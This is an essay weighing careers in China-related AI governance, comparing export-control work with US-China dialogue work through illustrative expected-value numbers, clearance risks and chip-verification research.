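80,000 Hours rates careers in China-related AI safety and governance as "sometimes recommended", meaning they will be the best option for some people who are an especially good fit. It describes its investigation as shallow. It recommends nine kinds of role and names an obstacle to most of them.

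| Role | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a Chinese AI company | May only speed up AI, and some of the companies are under US trade restrictions |
| Safety researcher at a Chinese university | Needs strong Chinese and top research credentials |
| Governance researcher at a Chinese think tank or university | Chinese citizenship matters most here |
| Researcher at a group with a long-term focus, such as GovAI | Few full-time posts on China |
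| Researcher on how people and AI systems cooperate | 80,000 Hours hasn't explored the Chinese side in depth |
| Translator or publishing adviser | Full-time work is hard to find |
| Policy adviser at a Chinese AI company | The job may mostly serve the company |
| Policy adviser at an American or British AI company | Few companies advertise such jobs with a focus on China |
| China analyst at an American or British think tank | A few posts need a security clearance |

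Most of these jobs are cooperative. Only the think tank analyst would normally work on export controls, and 80,000 Hours values that job partly because think tanks take part in track-two dialogues. The organization has not investigated jobs advising Western governments on China and technology, where officials write the controls. It never compared cooperative work with competitive work, so the rating doesn't show that cooperative work is better.

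80,000 Hours expects the median person working on coordination between China and the West to have little impact. To have a large one, a specialist has to be in the right place at the right time and have the judgement to push decisions in a good direction. AI also has to be as consequential as people fear, and the coordination problem has to be one that people can solve but won't solve without help. If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance of holding, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. 80,000 Hours gives no figure and says only that the combination is somewhat unlikely. It still recommends the path, because the impact could be very large if all four hold and because China expertise is useful in other careers. Someone who designs chip controls faces much the same conditions.

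80,000 Hours also warns that people on this path can do harm. One person who acts alone on a mistaken judgement can damage the whole field, and a compromise a specialist helps arrange may let someone else misuse AI.

80,000 Hours supports its call for more people by estimating that fewer than 100 worked full-time on China-Western coordination as of 2021. That estimate rests on very little evidence. In October 2021, it counted 60 staff at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit, three of whom (5 per cent) worked on China-related topics. From this it guessed that less than a tenth of the whole field did. When it revised its review, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, it replaced the 2021 lists of employers with lists for 2026 but kept the rating and the estimate.

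Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the same group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that about 500 people work full-time on the non-technical side of AI safety, including policy and advocacy, up from 100 in 2022. It gives no figure for China. If the share working on China is still between 5 and 10 per cent, there are 25 to 50 of them. But if there were 50 to 100 in 2021 and their number grew by 30 per cent a year, the post's rate for non-technical work, there would be roughly 190 to 370 in 2026. The field is small either way, but "fewer than 100" is too old and too rough to show how much one more person would matter.

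### What the specialist believes

Specialists disagree about whether American companies would use a lead to work on safety, whether Chinese control of powerful AI would be nearly as bad as humans losing control of it, and whether pressure makes Beijing more willing to accept limits. A specialist needs a firm view only on the questions that would change which job they take.

Suppose a specialist has two offers, one to design chip controls for the US government and one to run a dialogue between American and Chinese safety researchers. The numbers here are invented. A job worth +1 reduces catastrophic risk by some fixed amount, and a job worth −1 raises it by the same amount. If the leverage argument is right, the controls job is worth +1, because pressure leads to an agreement. If the argument is wrong, the job is worth −1, because the controls add to mistrust and speed up the race. The dialogue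 job is worth +0.3 either way.

The specialist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the leverage argument is right. The controls job is then worth (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −1) = +0.2. That is less than the dialogue job's sure +0.3, so they should take the dialogue job. A colleague with the same offers who puts the chance at 75 per cent should take the controls job, which is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 to them.

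| Chance that the leverage argument is right | Controls job | Dialogue job | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | +0.3 | Dialogue |
| 60% | +0.2 | +0.3 | Dialogue |
| 65% | +0.3 | +0.3 | Equal |
| 75% | +0.5 | +0.3 | Controls |

An article in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on scarce resources, which gives them more reason to follow the government's priorities. Someone persuaded by this argument might put the chance as low as 30 per cent. For that person, doing nothing would be better than designing controls.

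The result also depends on how much the specialist minds doing harm. If harm counts double, the controls job is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 to the colleague who sees a 75 per cent chance of doing good, so the dialogue job, at +0.3, is again the better choice. The dialogue job's value is uncertain too. Its +0.3 could be the average of a 30 per cent chance of achieving +1 and a 70 per cent chance of achieving nothing, which would fit what 80,000 Hours expects of the median person.

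No one can determine from the record of US-China talks whether the right figure is 60 or 75 per cent, so a specialist whose estimate falls in that range should probably choose on other grounds.

### How many others could do the job

A specialist who takes a job adds only the difference between what they would achieve and what the next applicant would have achieved. The colleague who values the controls job at +0.5 adds only 0.15 by taking it if the next applicant would achieve 70 per cent as much. The same colleague adds 0.18 by taking the dialogue job, valued at +0.3, if the next applicant there would achieve 40 per cent as much. So someone who believes in leverage could still do more good by running the dialogue.

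The supply of junior applicants is growing. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships that year, and people from its programmes went on to the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute, among other places. Probably few of them can read a Chinese technical standard. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide first published by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours in 2018, estimates that an English speaker can reach conversational Chinese in 6 to 18 months of full-time study, but that the written language takes at least several years. People who can also judge AI models or chips are presumably rarer.

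Cooperative work may be a small field because few employers pay for it, so its size alone doesn't show that each new person matters more. If ten good candidates apply for the only dialogue post, whoever gets it may add as little as another export control analyst would. Someone who brings their own funding, or starts a project that nobody else would have started, adds more. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who can't get a full-time post at a group like GovAI offer to do China projects for it as volunteers or contractors.

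For many specialists, citizenship settles part of the question. It limits who can get an American clearance, and at Chinese institutes close to the government it helps to be Chinese and to have studied at a university such as Peking or Tsinghua. Nationality usually matters little in coordination work, where 80,000 Hours thinks a mix of nationalities is often useful. 80,000 Hours also warns that people with close ties to China face more scrutiny in the United States, even in jobs that need no clearance. A Chinese citizen at a British university may therefore have no realistic route to an American controls job, even if they strongly believe in leverage.

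### Changing an institution from inside

People sometimes take a job they consider harmful because they expect to do less harm in it than someone else would. Suppose a specialist thinks the leverage argument has a 40 per cent chance of being right, which makes the controls job worth −0.2. If they could halve the harm by arguing for narrower rules, taking the job would add 0.1 compared with leaving it to a typical applicant. The dialogue job would add 0.3, assuming nobody else would do it. The argument that someone else would do more harm can be used to defend almost any job, so it needs an honest estimate of how much one person can change.

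There are some reasons to doubt the value of working inside the American government. In June 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described a problem that more trust would not solve. Neither government has a body that can test AI models and also has authority over national security, and in the United States, agency leadership turns over substantially every four years. Without officials who can define thresholds and follow through, the roadmap warns, agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". An insider may therefore see a new administration undo their work. But the incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September still had no agreed threshold for its use, and a mid-level official who understands both model testing and Chinese ministries could do a lot to supply one.

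An adviser inside an AI company depends even more on the people in charge. 80,000 Hours recommends safety research at a Chinese company only under leaders who already care about the risks, since it is hard for employees to change leaders' minds. It adds that companies sometimes take safety seriously only after a widely reported accident, so an adviser may spend years building contacts before achieving much. During those years, the specialist's own views may shift toward those of their colleagues.

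In dialogue work, one person can matter a great deal to the network but have very little effect on policy. An organiser who leaves may take relationships with them that a successor would need years to rebuild. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how joint research grew while official cooperation broke down, partly because many of the people involved already knew one another. It also raises the question of why the research so rarely reaches policy.

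### Moves that are hard to undo

Time in China can make it harder to work for the US government later, but doesn't rule it out. The US-China Education Trust's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), written with guidance from the State Department and the FBI, explains that a stay there may make a security clearance slower and more complicated. Investigators have to confirm where an applicant lived and whom they met, which is difficult in China. The Trust advises travellers to record the dates and purpose of every stay, keep visas and transcripts, find Americans who can vouch for them, and document any Chinese funding or bank accounts.

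80,000 Hours is more pessimistic, having heard that a background in China, or possibly even a visit, could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. The Trust's advice is probably the better guide for Americans, because US agencies contributed to it. Matthew Pottinger became deputy national security adviser after reporting from Beijing for seven years. Working for Huawei, Z.ai or SenseTime is riskier than studying in China, because the US restricts trade with all three.

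A few trips to China end in detention. In Kunming in June 2026, the Chinese authorities detained an American scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of espionage, although a Chinese academic institution had invited the scholar. The Trust calls such detentions rare. It cites surveys of more than 500 China scholars in which about 9 per cent said they had been invited "to tea", a euphemism for questioning.

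A specialist who moves from controls to dialogue may lose trust, which they can't restore by keeping good records, whereas moving the other way mostly takes time. Officials can move to dialogue because Beijing has to meet whomever Washington sends, as Tarun Chhabra's role in Geneva and Scott Bessent's in Shenzhen show. An unofficial organiser needs an invitation, and a Chinese professor may not want to invite someone who spent three years restricting the professor's university. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours describes a Chinese blacklisting as a nearly irreversible setback for an organisation and warns that a badly chosen public message can do harm for years.

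The invented numbers show why it is useful to keep both options open. Suppose the specialist who puts the chance that leverage works at 60 per cent will find out in two years, and can still take either job then. They will take the controls job if leverage works and the dialogue job if it doesn't, which is worth (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.3) = +0.72, compared with +0.3 for committing to the dialogue job now. The calculation ignores whatever the specialist could have achieved in those two years and assumes the evidence will be clear, so the real benefit of waiting is smaller.

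### Jobs that serve both sides

Some specialists try to avoid the choice by doing work that everyone needs, most obviously by assessing Chinese AI accurately. These assessments can calm officials who think China is about to overtake the United States, and can also help officials find gaps in the controls.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, about the World AI Conference in Shanghai, shows how the same conversations can inform both kinds of work. Chinese practitioners repeatedly told the visitors that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. They also said that developers still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware of a kind the United States bars from China, which they used through partners abroad. The first finding could reassure a reader worried about a race. An official at BIS could use the second to argue for restricting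 rented chips, as the bureau did later that year. Nothing shows that BIS relied on this account, but practitioners who suspect that their remarks will end up in an export rule have a reason to say less next time.

An assessor can choose what to publish, and leaving out the names of companies or cloud providers may protect sources without making the overall picture less accurate. But the assessor can't control how officials use the assessment, and better information doesn't always make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn how close they are take more risks.

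Verification research can support both cooperation and competition. Any agreement on AI would need it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that rival states might cooperate only if each can check that the other is complying. But some of the most practical work on verification aims at enforcing export controls.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that governments or companies could adopt within about a year. One checks a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic can also cause delays. The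 method does not help much while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using it to decide where to send inspectors, who would check serial numbers and test whether machines work. American prosecutors say that the smugglers in the Supermicro case set up dummy servers with copied labels, and that one man posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

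Avellar and Grunewald argue that using these methods for export controls would test tools that could later support international agreements. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows language from Cold War arms control and lets each government use its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance. An analyst who now looks for smuggled chips could use some of the same skills under such a treaty.

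Verifying an international agreement would mean facing a much stronger opponent, though. A method for enforcing export controls only has to make smuggling more expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers agreements that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade, and checks designed to stop resellers might not be enough.

Beijing has already reacted to location checks as hostile. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to carry security features that may include location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had "backdoors". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the official notice, which cited American lawmakers'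 calls for tracking features. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators also feared someone could switch the chips off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats location checks as part of American monitoring of chips throughout their working lives.

A verification method is neutral only if both governments can use it and learn from it. Location checks on American chips let Washington see where Chinese companies keep their hardware, but Beijing learns nothing about American data centres. A researcher who wants to support an agreement could design checks that also cover Huawei's chips, publish the method so that Chinese engineers can look for hidden functions, and invite Chinese colleagues to test it. Each step would make the work less useful to BIS and probably harder to fund from an American enforcement budget. Research that a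 funder would support only if it applied to China alone is competitive work.

Research on how to detect dangerous abilities in AI models is more likely to help both countries, since each government could use the methods on its own country's models. The specialist would still have to withhold the details that RAND worries could leak.

### Specialising or moving between the two

People who do cooperative work benefit from staying in it for years, because Chinese colleagues may speak more freely to someone they have known for a decade and whose record they trust. Export controls also take years to learn, because the rules change often and enforcing them requires understanding chips, shipping documents and company ownership. A field of a few hundred people, perhaps fewer, may gain more from specialists in each subject than from many people who know a little of both.

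Moving between the two kinds of work also has advantages. Someone who has done both knows which concession on chips would matter to Beijing and which promise on safety an inspector could check. Chris McGuire, for example, brought what he had learned from nuclear arms control to his work on chips. A specialist who changes jobs also hears from colleagues with different assumptions, and can act on new evidence about leverage more easily because their whole career doesn't rest on one approach.

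The order matters for anyone who plans to do both. An American who first studies or works on dialogue in China, keeps careful records and then applies for a security clearance will probably face delays. One who starts in the Commerce Department and later tries to organise unofficial meetings may find that Chinese institutions have stopped replying. Starting with dialogue therefore seems to rule out fewer options, though specialists who can only get a government job at first might move to official talks later.

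How soon someone expects dangerous AI matters as much. A specialist who expects it within three years has no time to learn formal Chinese or wait for a security clearance, and should probably take the job they can already do well. One who expects it in fifteen years has time to learn the language, work in both fields and change their mind.
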